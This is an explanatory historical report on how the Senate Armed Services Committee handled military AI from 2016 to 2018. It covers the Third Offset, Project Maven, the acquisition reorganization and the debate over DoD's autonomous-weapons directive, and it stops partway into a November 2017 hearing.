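# The Senate Armed Services Committee and military AI, 2016 to 2018

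## How the committee works and what the Third Offset was

The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) oversees the Department of Defense (DoD) and writes the Senate's version of the yearly defense policy bill. Between 2016 and 2018 it began to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) as a military matter. Most of the initiative came from DoD, which pursued three efforts in those years. The Third Offset was meant to regain a military lead over China and Russia through new technology. Project Maven, begun in April 2017, applied machine learning to drone video. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was set up in June 2018 to speed the use of AI across the department.

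John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, chaired SASC from January 2015 until his death in August 2018. Jack Reed of Rhode Island was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. By 2018 Christian Brose was the majority's staff director. The committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities (the Emerging Threats subcommittee) handled defense research and new technology. It held its own hearings and prepared its own part of the bill. Deb Fischer of Nebraska chaired it in the spring of 2016, and Bill Nelson of Florida was its ranking member.

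### The committee's means of influence

SASC cannot order DoD to build or buy anything by itself. It can question officials, help decide who gets senior posts, and write law.

Hearings follow the budget calendar. The president's budget request normally reaches Congress in early February. The committee then invites DoD's civilian and military leaders to testify on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the making of the defense bill. Subcommittees hold narrower hearings on their own subjects. A witness usually submits a written statement and then takes a few minutes of questions from each senator. Senators who want more detail can send written questions afterwards, known as questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. These answers can be more exact than the spoken testimony, but the questions are weaker evidence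 of a senator's own interest because staff often draft them.

Confirmation gives the committee influence over officials before they take office. The Senate must approve the president's nominees for senior DoD posts, and SASC questions them in writing and in person before voting on whether to send a nomination to the full Senate. Ideas sometimes come up in these hearings before they become prominent. Robert Work, later the main advocate of the Third Offset, came before the committee after President Obama chose him in 2009 to be Under Secretary of the Navy. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Work told the committee the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies".

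The committee's strongest tool is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed for every fiscal year since the early 1960s. The NDAA sets defense policy, creates or continues programs, and recommends how much to spend on them. The money itself comes from separate appropriations acts written by other committees, so the figures in SASC's funding tables only authorize and recommend spending. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless considers the NDAA a fairly reliable indicator of how Congress will later fund particular programs.

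Each subcommittee amends a draft by its chair and passes it to the full committee, which does the same with the whole bill. SASC does most of this work, called markup, in closed session. Outsiders can read the resulting text and most of the recorded votes, but seldom the discussion that led to a clause. After the Senate and House have each passed a bill, members of both chambers negotiate a common version. A provision in the final act may therefore have started in the House, and readers need to check the earlier versions or the negotiators' explanatory statement to find out whether SASC wrote it.

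With its bill, the committee also publishes a report that explains each section and contains "items of special interest". Some of these items only express a view, while others instruct a named official to do something by a given date, such as deliver a briefing or a plan. These instructions are not law, but DoD officials generally treat them as a mandate from Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's structure. The full Senate does not debate or amend the report, so it is a better guide to the committee's own thinking than the final act.

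### The two Cold War offsets

An offset strategy is an attempt to make up for an opponent's strength without copying it. *Third Offset Technology Strategy* (Welby, 2016), a written statement for the Emerging Threats subcommittee by DoD's chief technology officer, described it as shifting a competition toward an area where the United States has a lasting advantage. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, an April 2016 speech in Brussels, Work said the United States would never try to match its opponents tank for tank, plane for plane or person for person. He thought doing so would be uneconomical, and that it was wrong for democracies to keep armies of the necessary size.

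DoD officials explained the idea with two cases from the Cold War. In the early 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe. President Eisenhower believed that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied instead on the threat of nuclear retaliation, including with small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Miniaturization made this possible. According to Work, engineers reduced a 5,000-pound bomb to about 150 pounds.

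The threat lost credibility as the Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal equal to the American one. A president who used even a small nuclear weapon now risked a full exchange, so Soviet planners had reason to doubt that any president would do it. A DoD study begun in 1973, the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, suggested that conventional weapons could serve as a substitute if they were accurate enough to hit almost every time. The Soviets planned to attack a single point in NATO's line with successive waves of troops. With precision weapons, NATO could hope to destroy the later waves before they reached the front.

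Accurate missiles needed something to find the targets and something to pass the information on, so the other two parts of the second offset were sensors and what the military calls a battle network. Work explained the term with the British air defenses of the Second World War. Radar and lookouts formed the sensor grid, underground command posts took in the reports and decided where to send aircraft, and fighters and antiaircraft guns did the shooting. In the American version, aircraft and satellites watched the ground and guided missiles struck the targets. Work said that by 1984 the Soviet general staff had accepted that it could not reach its aims in a conventional war.

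Historians are more careful about this story. Gentile and colleagues point out that nobody in Eisenhower's time called the policy an offset, and that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so neither strategy faced the test its designers had in mind. Work picked up the term from a talk, posted on YouTube in January 2014, by Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in developing stealth aircraft. These points don't make the two cases false, but Congress heard a simplified version of both, as part of an argument for a new policy.

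### Why the Pentagon wanted a third

On November 15, 2014, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California and said it should grow into a third offset strategy. Hagel (2014) wrote in *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* that this was needed because China and Russia had bought advanced aircraft, submarines, and longer-range, more accurate missiles while the United States spent more than a decade on "grinding stability operations". He listed robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data, and advanced manufacturing as the fields in which DoD should look for breakthroughs, but did not name AI.

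Hagel put Work in charge. Work was by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, DoD's second-ranking official. He had spent 27 years in the Marine Corps and much of the time since at think tanks, where he had co-written a report on war in "the robotic age". He served as deputy under three secretaries, until July 2017, and founded Project Maven in his last months in the job.

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work gave the most detailed public account of his thinking in a December 2015 speech to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum*, argued that at least two large states were close to matching the United States in guided weapons, and that the technology was spreading to Iran and to armed groups such as Hezbollah. American war plans assumed that forces could cross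 an ocean and then overpower whoever they met. An enemy with long-range missiles as accurate as America's could hit those forces on the way and after they arrived, while also attacking their computers and radio links. Work cited eastern Ukraine as a warning. Ukrainian commanders had reported that Russian artillery found them within minutes of their using the radio, and Russian jamming of GPS signals had brought down their drones.

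In the 1970s, government laboratories had produced stealth and guided weapons, and DoD could assume that the Soviet Union would struggle to follow. Advances in AI came from commercial companies and were open to any country that could buy or copy them. Robert Work therefore did not promise a lasting lead. He expected rivals to follow quickly and wanted the United States to keep moving ahead of them.

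AI became central to the plan through a study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise DoD. Its members told Work that AI and autonomy had reached a turning point, though they could not prove it scientifically. In a November 2015 conversation, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work added that three separate internal reviews had agreed about 70 to 75 percent of the time. This agreement gives the choice some support, though all three reviews came from the same department and dealt with the same military problem.

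### Five uses for AI and autonomy

Work divided the technology into five "building blocks". He began with learning systems, for tasks that people do too slowly. His best example was electronic warfare. An American jet that met an unfamiliar enemy signal could not counter it on that flight. Specialists had to study the signal afterwards and devise a response. Two programs at DARPA, the DoD agency for advanced research, were meant to let software devise the response during the mission.

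In human-machine collaboration, the computer would prepare information and a person would decide. The F-35 fighter's helmet, for example, gathers data from all around the aircraft and displays it in front of the pilot's eyes. Assisted human operations meant equipment that helps a person do a physical job, such as wearable electronics with "combat apps" for infantry. Work distinguished this from enhancing soldiers themselves, which he said adversaries were pursuing but the United States had not decided to do.

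Combat teaming paired crewed and uncrewed machines, as when the Army's Apache helicopter flies with the Gray Eagle drone. The last category was networked autonomous weapons built to keep working under cyber and electronic attack, such as the Small Diameter Bomb, which DoD was modifying to navigate without GPS. Work called these weapons "autonomous" in his summary but "semi-autonomous" in his fuller description, and Welby's description also used "semi-autonomous".

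A learning network would connect all five. Work imagined a commander firing seven missiles at a group of warships. One missile flies high and watches how the ships defend themselves. It reports an unfamiliar tactic, a learning system suggests a response, and the commander changes the software of the next seven missiles before launching them. Work admitted that many people inside DoD doubted that anyone could build and protect such a network.

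Work used the term AI loosely in these examples. Software that learns to counter a new signal is AI by most definitions, but a bomb that flies without GPS doesn't have to learn anything. In Brussels, Work also counted a car's cruise control as narrow AI. By that measure DoD already owned a great deal of AI, and readers could learn little from a list of Third Offset projects about how much machine learning the armed forces were using.

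### Human control, and whether it was a strategy

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Work told an Air Force conference in 2016 that the aim was to improve and speed up human control of forces. He said nobody was trying to build Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films. In Brussels he said that humans would "always be the ones who make decisions on lethal force".

Work accepted that machines could act on their own in defense. If sixty missiles are approaching, no person can sort them in time, so a human decides to switch the system on and the machine follows its programming. He had earlier cited Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not fire at those that will hit empty ground. He ruled out a weapon that selects a person to shoot from a group. His prepared remarks did not address the harder cases in between, such as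 a missile that chooses among several ships after a human has launched it.

The argument for human control was partly that it would give a military advantage. Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation because they distrust their own people. His evidence was that the Soviet Union had planned a completely automated strike system, and he also quoted the Russian chief of the general staff on the prospect of entirely robotic units. He bet that people who had grown up with computers in a democracy would beat those who had done so under an authoritarian government. To show the value of pairing people with machines, he cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and machines.

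Kori Schake, writing for the Hoover Institution in October 2016, did not accept that all this amounted to a strategy and called it "a set of technology investments". Schake argued that the earlier offsets had each begun with a question, how to make defense affordable in the 1950s and how to do without nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but that the purpose of the third was not defined clearly enough for it to have one. This is a little unfair to Work. He did identify the problem of fighting an enemy with equally good missiles, and he repeatedly said that technology was useless without new ways of organizing and fighting. But he said much more about the technology than about those new ways, and Welby conceded that the Third Offset was "not a formal document".

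That was awkward for Congress, whose help Work wanted. An offset takes longer than one presidency, and he hoped lawmakers would continue this one after he left. When he spoke of working with Congress at the U.S. Department of Defense's November 2015 event, the two members he named were Randy Forbes and Mac Thornberry, both of the House Armed Services Committee. SASC works on programs, budget lines and clauses of law, but the Third Offset gave it no single plan to approve or reject, so senators who wanted to know what it contained had to ask.

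## The committee examines the Third Offset, 2015 to early 2017

In the fall of 2015, SASC held a series of hearings on whether DoD was organized for the wars it might have to fight. The November 3 hearing was about the future of warfare, and all four witnesses came from outside the government. Keith Alexander had run the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. Bryan Clark, Paul Scharre and Peter Singer worked at think tanks, Scharre at the Center for a New American Security.

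In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Future of Warfare* (2016), McCain listed the technologies he thought were advancing fastest: cyber and space capabilities, robotics, unmanned systems, miniaturization, directed energy (lasers and microwave weapons), hypersonics (weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and data analytics. He did not name AI, though robotics and data analytics overlap with it.

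McCain spent more time on how DoD bought technology. He said the four largest American defense contractors together spent only 27 percent as much as Google on research and development, and that commercial companies worked in 18-month cycles while DoD's took 18 years. He also wanted the armed forces to rethink how they fought. He said all the major powers had tanks before the Second World War, but most saw them as mobile artillery or armored cavalry, and only the Germans built a new way of fighting around them.

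Reed grouped AI with nanotechnology and biotechnology as fields whose growing use would require new regulations, and said that complex robotic systems would need new military concepts. He did not say what the regulations should cover.

### What the witnesses said about machines that decide

Singer gave AI the most prominent place in spoken testimony. He listed it with sensors, big data and battle-management software among several potentially game-changing technologies. He expected these to change the "OODA loop", the military's term for the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

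Scharre told the senators about swarms, large numbers of cheap machines that coordinate their actions. American ships and aircraft had become so expensive that the country could afford fewer and fewer, which gave an enemy with accurate missiles fewer targets to hit. A swarm would spread the risk over many machines. Scharre thought the technology was within reach and that the main obstacle was unwillingness to experiment with new ways of fighting.

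Scharre's written statement described the risks in more detail. Machines could beat people at narrow tasks such as chess, but he called their intelligence "brittle" because they can fail suddenly and badly in conditions their designers did not plan for. He cited the crash of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to the American stock market losing nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. He also cited the Army's Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and said its automation played a part. He suggested "human circuit breakers", people placed so that they can stop a failing system, even if this causes some delay. He conceded that at least 30 countries already relied on automated defenses against rockets and missiles, and he saw no easy answer to the conflict between speed and control.

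Clark was the most critical of the Third Offset itself. He wrote that the Cold War offsets had concentrated money on a few ideas about how to fight, but DoD's current plans covered a wide range of technologies without such ideas and shifted little money. He compared this to watering all the flowers in the hope that some would turn into trees.

The senators asked mostly about cyberattacks, but also about Edward Snowden, Russia and the National Guard. None of them used the term AI in a question. McCain asked Singer whether the F-35 would be the last manned fighter. Singer was unsure, but compared the F-35 with the Gloster Gladiator, a British biplane that was out of date before its development was finished. Fischer asked whether technology could replace infantry. Scharre thought that robots could help take ground, but that holding it would still require people who could sit down with tribal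 elders.

The one exchange about taking humans out of a decision concerned cyberwar. Alexander had testified that an attack could travel halfway around the world in 67 milliseconds, which left no time for a person in the loop. Angus King, an independent from Maine, called this "very chilling" and asked how the country could prepare a response that involved no human discretion. Alexander answered in writing that some responses could be programmed in advance, within policies set by the president, and that Congress and the administration should agree on the rules after a series of war games.

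Singer had already given the committee a reason to doubt the premise. He said victims took an average of 205 days to discover a cyberattack, and that the best response was often to pause and study the intruder. He and Alexander were partly talking about different things, since Alexander was worried about sudden destructive attacks and Singer's average covered attacks of all kinds. Nobody took up the disagreement, though a senator could have used it to start asking when a machine really has to act alone.

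### What was in the $3.6 billion

Five months later, on April 12, 2016, the Emerging Threats subcommittee held a hearing on the Third Offset alone. It lasted just under an hour and a half, and seven senators attended some part of it. Fischer opened by complaining that DoD's leaders had spoken at length about the strategy, but mostly about "abstract ideas and the general importance of innovation" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, 2016). She wanted to know what activities the strategy consisted of and how far they differed from what DoD had done before.

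Three officials came to tell her: Stephen Welby, the chief technology officer; Arati Prabhakar, the director of DARPA; and William Roper, the head of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for weapons the armed forces already owned.

Welby said DoD had identified more than $3.6 billion in its request for fiscal year 2017, and $18 billion over its five-year plan, for advanced capabilities to be used against the strongest opponents. He said that "these investments and others" supported the Third Offset, so the figures did not cover all of it. They did not measure AI spending either. When Fischer asked what DoD was doing differently in this budget, Welby started with hypersonic weapons, where the number of systems going to the test range would rise by half. He then discussed unmanned undersea vehicles, laboratories, outreach to commercial companies, and experiments with prototypes,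 without mentioning AI.

Fischer asked for a breakdown of the $3.6 billion by program. Welby replied that some of the details were classified, but he agreed to provide the breakdown when she asked again. The transcript has only a placeholder for his answer.

The other two witnesses showed how hard it was to say where the Third Offset began. Prabhakar said it had not significantly changed how DARPA started its programs, which already included AI, but that the armed services now wanted the results. Her example was Sea Hunter, a ship designed to cross thousands of miles of open sea without a crew, which DARPA had christened the week before. The agency had begun the project alone, partly because the Navy was occupied with ongoing wars, but the two were now planning experiments together.

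Roper's projects were further from AI. He compared the armed forces to a football team whose opponents had watched 20 years of film, and his office's work to inventing trick plays. For instance, the office had worked with the Navy to turn the Standard Missile-6, built to defend ships, into a weapon for attacking them. This made sense as a quick way to surprise an enemy, but it also meant that a strategy Work had presented as centered on autonomy and AI included repurposing an existing missile.

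Nelson said Congress should support the president's request "and then double it". Unlike some other senators, he declined to ask the witnesses for details in public because foreign spies would be listening, and instead invited his colleagues to a classified session. Some senators may therefore have known more about these programs than the public record shows.

Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, asked how much of the $100 million Congress had provided the year before for offset technology had gone to directed energy, which the committee had wanted DoD to consider. None had yet, because DoD was still choosing among proposals from the services and the regional commands. Welby expected to have details within a week or two and thought about 20 percent, or some $20 million, would go to directed energy. Heinrich had worked on lasers and microwaves at an Air Force laboratory, and that morning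 he had introduced a bill with James Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, to let DoD buy such weapons faster. He knew the technology well enough to follow its funding and propose legislation on it, and AI had no comparable advocate on the subcommittee that day.

### Networks, pay and an Army data system

Fischer worried that the armed forces would come to depend on technology that an enemy could disable cheaply, and gave satellites as an example. Roper expected a move toward large groups of satellites that could keep working if some were lost. He also thought the main American advantage was the experience of the people using the equipment. Prabhakar compared the danger to drivers following the blue dot on a GPS map and no longer using their own judgment.

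She then turned to the network that was supposed to connect all the parts of the Third Offset. DoD had promised in a fact sheet that it would be "cyber-hardened", but adversaries were still getting into existing networks. She asked whether DoD should secure the network before building things that relied on it.

Welby answered that the two could be designed together, and that autonomy would help because a machine that can follow general directions needs less contact with its operator. He compared such a machine to a soldier sent up a hill with orders to call if he sees something he needs help with. In recent simulations, DoD had found that people could keep control of some unmanned systems with very little bandwidth, and a smaller connection is easier to protect.

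This was a reasonable answer about jamming and the clearest explanation in the hearing of why DoD wanted autonomous machines, but it was less reassuring about control. When a machine reports back less often, its designers have to decide more in advance about what it may do on its own, especially if it is armed. Fischer did not ask about that, and instead asked whether DoD could now give up some of its radio spectrum, which the Senate Commerce Committee was discussing. Welby said DoD needed all the spectrum it had and more.

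Tim Kaine, a Democrat from Virginia, asked whether DoD still had people who could make good decisions about buying advanced technology. Business contacts had told him that furloughs and budget cuts had damaged the acquisition workforce. Welby was less concerned about numbers than about talent. He said he understood that Google had just given a 20 percent raise to everyone with "cyber" in their job title. In AI, advanced computer science and synthetic biology, he said, people often gave up several times their salary to work for DoD. If the government could not employ them, he said, it would have to find ways to work with them from outside, and it would still need enough in-house knowledge to judge what it was buying.

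Apart from this answer, the term "artificial intelligence" came up only in Prabhakar's opening remarks. In his opening statement, Welby had spoken of "advanced algorithms and software intelligence" that would find patterns in large amounts of data and react faster than people. No senator followed up on this.

Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, came closest to the practical problem of getting soldiers to use such software when he asked about the Army's version of the Distributed Common Ground System, which collects and shares intelligence. The Army had been developing it since the late 1990s, with delays and cost overruns, and Cotton asked whether the Army should buy a commercial product instead. Welby said he did not know the program well enough to say. Roper had no opinion on the system as a whole, but he described his office's work with the Marine Corps, which was testing commercial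 data tools that week in an exercise in the Philippines. Roper's office had built a common framework and display for applications supplied mostly by small companies, so the office could replace an application without changing what the user saw.

Cotton then asked whether a program with 120 applications made sense, and Roper found the idea appealing. The program was failing, and Cotton told him that, according to its project manager, commanders and soldiers used an average of five applications. Cotton recommended doing what Booker T. Washington was said to have done at his university, waiting to see where students wore down the grass before building the sidewalks. He admitted that the story might not be true. His point applied to AI as much as to any other software.

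### Splitting the acquisition office

McCain's public comments in 2016 were about unmanned aircraft and slow purchasing. In February he told the Defense Writers Group (2016), a forum for reporters, he believed the F-35 was the last manned fighter. The Navy planned to begin with a carrier drone for refueling other aircraft. He accepted this as a first step but thought it would be "insane" to stop there, and said DoD needed to examine unmanned aircraft "in every role and mission". He suggested that unmanned aircraft might allow the Navy to use smaller carriers. He also saw no reason why a drone operator had to be a qualified pilot, and proposed recruiting teenagers who played video games in their mothers' basements. He did not discuss how much autonomy unmanned aircraft should have.

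McCain's remedy for slow purchasing was to reorganize the Pentagon. In May 2016 SASC approved its version of the FY2017 NDAA by 23 votes to 3. A week later McCain explained it in a speech, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *New Demands on the Military and the 2017 National Defense Authorization Act* (2016). One office, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, was responsible for research, buying weapons and much of DoD's supply business. McCain said it had grown too big, tried to do too much, and put compliance ahead of innovation. He contrasted the F-35, which had been in development for 15 years, with his smartphone, which he replaced every 18 months. Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter had set up new offices to work with technology companies. McCain praised them but took the need for them as evidence that the normal system did not work.

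The committee's bill split the job in two. An Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would develop new technology, set acquisition policy and oversee the services as they developed and produced weapons. An Under Secretary for Management and Support would run the large businesses inside DoD, such as the agencies that supply fuel and parts, operate the military's grocery stores and pay the troops. McCain expected that the research under secretary would have time for technology without those businesses to run.

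DoD resisted McCain's plans. He had told the reporters in February that Pentagon officials wanted to keep the status quo on reorganization, as every bureaucracy did, and that they had fought the previous year's acquisition reforms before deciding they liked them. In the week of his May speech, Carter criticized the plan for the new research office. McCain replied that Carter was "misinformed", because the office would still oversee development and manufacturing. This answered the fear that research would lose touch with production, but it weakened McCain's case, because an official who set acquisition policy and supervised the making of weapons would keep much of the work that McCain thought had crowded out innovation.

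McCain did not present any of this as AI policy in the speech. The advances he listed as threats to American superiority were precision weapons, fighter aircraft, air and coastal defenses, and space and cyber capabilities. The connection to AI came later, when DoD needed a senior official to lead its work on AI.

President Obama signed the final act in December 2016. Section 901 kept the split but divided the duties differently from the committee's bill. It made the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering the chief technology officer of DoD and gave a separate Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment the supervision of acquisition, including production. The change took effect in February 2018. Michael Griffin, the first to hold the research post, later complained that it carried too little authority.

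The same act required the secretary of defense to write a National Defense Strategy, a classified document with a public summary, in place of the broader review that DoD had published every four years. Senators would now have a text to compare with the budget. They had no such document for the Third Offset, and Fischer's subcommittee had spent an afternoon trying to find out what that strategy contained. In January 2017, before the new administration had written its strategy, McCain set out his own priorities in a white paper, *Restoring American Power*, which recommended a base defense budget of $640 billion for fiscal year 2018.

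## Project Maven and the committee's questions in 2017

In April 2017, three months after McCain published his white paper, DoD began the first project to use deep learning, the most capable form of machine learning, in an American war. In an April 26 memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), Work wrote that DoD had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and needed to move much faster. He told a new team to start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS).

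DoD had far more drone video than people to watch it. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Nobody ever looked at most of the footage. After a roadside bomb went off, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person had come from, but much of their work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's director, told an intelligence conference that hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

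Outside experts had advised DoD to begin with a narrow, data-heavy task in which lives were not at stake and an occasional mistake would not be a disaster. The team had six members at first, none of them a specialist in AI or computer science. Marine Corps Col. Drew Cukor led it under Shanahan. Work wanted a report every month, the first within five days. He also told the team to bring together the other AI projects in defense intelligence, and to move on to other kinds of intelligence once it had succeeded with video.

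### From labeled video to the field

The team needed an object detector, a program that finds things such as vehicles in an image and sorts them into classes. Cukor said it would look for 38 classes of objects at first, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Such a program learns to recognize a truck from examples rather than written rules, so someone has to supply the examples.

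Project Maven began with people labeling footage. DoD analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the data, and a commercial company provided labeling services on both classified and unclassified networks. By December 2017 they had labeled more than 150,000 images, and they hoped to reach a million by the end of January. They needed so many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, on a crowded street, or in a blurred image.

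The next step was to train the detector, a neural network. In training, the network predicts what a labeled image contains, and the software compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. DoD had spent billions of dollars on moving to cloud computing but had built none of it for this kind of work, so the team set up its own clusters of graphics processors. The team looked to commercial companies for the algorithms.

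The team then added the detector to systems that analysts already used. The analysts told the developers what it got wrong, and the developers corrected and retrained it. Work had asked for results in 90-day rounds. In a normal DoD program, one organization finishes its stage before the next begins, and the process takes years. Allen wrote that Maven's team labeled data, built computers, trained algorithms and collected comments at the same time, and showed analysts early versions before the data set was complete.

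Analysts began using the first algorithms in real missions against ISIS in early December 2017, just over seven months after Work's memo. The team started with 10 sites and planned to reach 30 by mid-2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018).

There is much less evidence on how well the software worked. Allen called the project's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from its users, but gave no figures for how many objects the detector found, missed or misclassified. The only number Cukor gave was a goal that a single analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Praise from users is a poor substitute for a test against footage that people have already checked, because an analyst who relies on a detector may not notice what it fails to mark. Praise from working analysts is still some evidence,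 though, and DoD rarely delivers anything this fast. Allen also warned that an enemy could fool such software by altering an image in ways too small for a person to see, or by tampering with the training data.

### What Congress paid for

Robert Work created Project Maven by memo, without a vote in Congress. Congress's clearest role was authorizing money. According to Cassano (2018), in *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA*, the FY2018 act authorized $16 million for the project and the FY2019 act $93.1 million. Cassano called this a 580 percent increase, but the second figure is about 5.8 times the first, which is an increase of about 480 percent.

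Even the corrected percentage may make the growth look faster than it was. Between the two years, DoD moved Maven from a budget line for rapid prototyping to a separate line, where it was the largest item. In December 2017 Allen had already put the project's cost at about $70 million, which is hard to reconcile with $16 million unless DoD was also paying for it from other accounts. Both of Cassano's figures are for the final acts, so they do not show whether SASC had recommended more or less in its own bill. For FY2019 Congress authorized exactly what DoD had requested, so DoD, not the committee, proposed the increase.

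Senators would have had more trouble finding out what DoD spent on AI as a whole, because the funding tables had no separate line for it, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) pointed out. The Army's share, for example, was spread over lines for computer software, advanced computer science and ground robotics. DoD's unclassified investment in AI was just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016, but that total depended on what counted as AI. CRS suggested that Congress might create a separate line to make the spending visible.

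People also disagreed about whether DoD needed more money. Shanahan named funding as a barrier to further progress. Critics replied that the armed forces should make more use of research that companies had already paid for. Both sides could cite Maven, since the team started with commercial technology but still had to pay for labeling, computers and integration.

### Selva's confirmation hearing

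On July 18, 2017, SASC considered the renomination of Gen. Paul Selva as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. McCain was recovering from surgery, so Inhofe presided. Selva had collaborated with Work on the Third Offset. Reed opened by saying that DoD should continue the effort under the new secretary of defense, James Mattis.

Selva had already answered the Senate Armed Services Committee's written questions, *Advance Policy Questions for General Paul Selva, USAF* (2017). The section on America's technological lead asked whether the armed forces had the right mix of manned and unmanned capabilities, but did not ask about AI. Selva replied that the forces had the right shape, though rivals had eroded their advantage in long-range manned capabilities. He did not comment on unmanned ones.

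The senators went further in person, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017). Reed brought up AI in his first question, whereas no senator had used the term in a question at the 2015 hearing on future warfare or the 2016 hearing on the Third Offset. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, DoD's office in Silicon Valley, was working on inexpensive satellites and on AI to analyze what they collected. Reed thought DoD urgently needed this capability over Korea, and he had heard that the office was about to run out of money. Selva said a proposal to move funds to it was on its way.

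King asked how the Third Offset applied to today's more varied threats. Selva answered that DoD was mainly examining AI and human-machine teaming, so that American forces could understand a battle and react faster than their opponents. He added that defending computer networks at machine speed was "an absolute requirement". King had found the idea of an automatic response to cyberattack chilling in 2015, but this time he moved on to a question about the Vietnam War.

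Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, worried that DoD was moving too slowly. Selva recommended building prototypes quickly and accepting that some would fail. He said DoD was already working with Silicon Valley companies on software for "automatic target recognition and change detection". This closely resembles Maven, which he did not name. Warren had run over her time and did not ask what the software was for. Heinrich then returned to the Third Offset to ask about directed energy, as he had the year before.

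Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, asked the most detailed questions about autonomy. He had recently met Army officials to discuss their plans for robots and autonomous systems, and he wanted to know how far each service had got. Selva said all the services were working on such systems. He declined to give details in public, especially about air defense and getting into defended areas, because he said doing so would expose weaknesses DoD had found in its opponents.

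Peters then turned to DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. He said that DoD would not let a machine take lethal action without a human operator in the decision, and that the directive was due to expire later that year. He also cited a press report that Russia wanted weapons with neural networks that could identify and attack targets. He asked Selva what he thought of the Russian work and whether DoD would renew the policy.

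Selva predicted "a raucous debate" within DoD about whether to take humans out of lethal decisions. He favored keeping them in. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish between targets and use proportionate force, and he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He thought DoD should still study autonomous weapons to find and exploit their vulnerabilities. He said that without the ethical rules of war, people might "unleash on humanity" robots they could not control. He considered that danger far off but worth dealing with now.

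### What Directive 3000.09 says

Peters had described a stricter rule than the Department of Defense had. The department's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

The directive separates semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. DoD can approve semi-autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, through its normal process. If a drone carrying such a weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets. DoD can also use the normal process to approve autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. It can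 do the same for autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle under human supervision when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle, but these weapons may not select humans as targets.

Any other autonomous weapon needs special approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before DoD fields it. These officials must be satisfied with its testing, safeguards and legality. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive these requirements, except for the legal review. The directive therefore makes it difficult to field a lethal weapon that chooses its own targets, but does not forbid it.

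Peters was also wrong about the date. The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive called for a review within five years, but even without one it would not have expired until November 2022. DoD issued an updated version with no expiry clause in May 2017, two months before the hearing. Selva corrected neither mistake and said he wanted to keep "that restriction", so the public record shows a senator and a senior general agreeing on a ban that DoD's policy did not contain.

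Scharre had told the committee about automated missile defenses in 2015. Three days after the hearing, in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2017) also pointed to Israel's Harpy drone, which went further because it could circle over an area, look for enemy radars and attack them without human approval. Israel had sold it to China and four other countries. The Harpy attacks equipment, so it does not quite fit Selva's picture of a robot deciding whether to kill a person, though people may well be standing next to the radar.

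The Senate confirmed Selva by unanimous consent at the end of July 2017, less than two weeks after he testified. Human Rights Watch (2023) later criticized DoD for never making clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is. The vagueness is useful because it lets one standard cover both a ship's missile defenses and an armed drone, but it also makes it hard for a senator to tell whether a given weapon complies. DoD kept the wording when it updated the directive in January 2023.

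### Two witnesses against the fashion for AI

McCain chaired again on November 30, when five outside experts advised SASC on the National Defense Strategy that the committee had required DoD to write. His opening statement was about competition with Russia and China, late budgets and the need to choose priorities. Reed added AI and autonomous vehicles to the challenges the strategy had to address.

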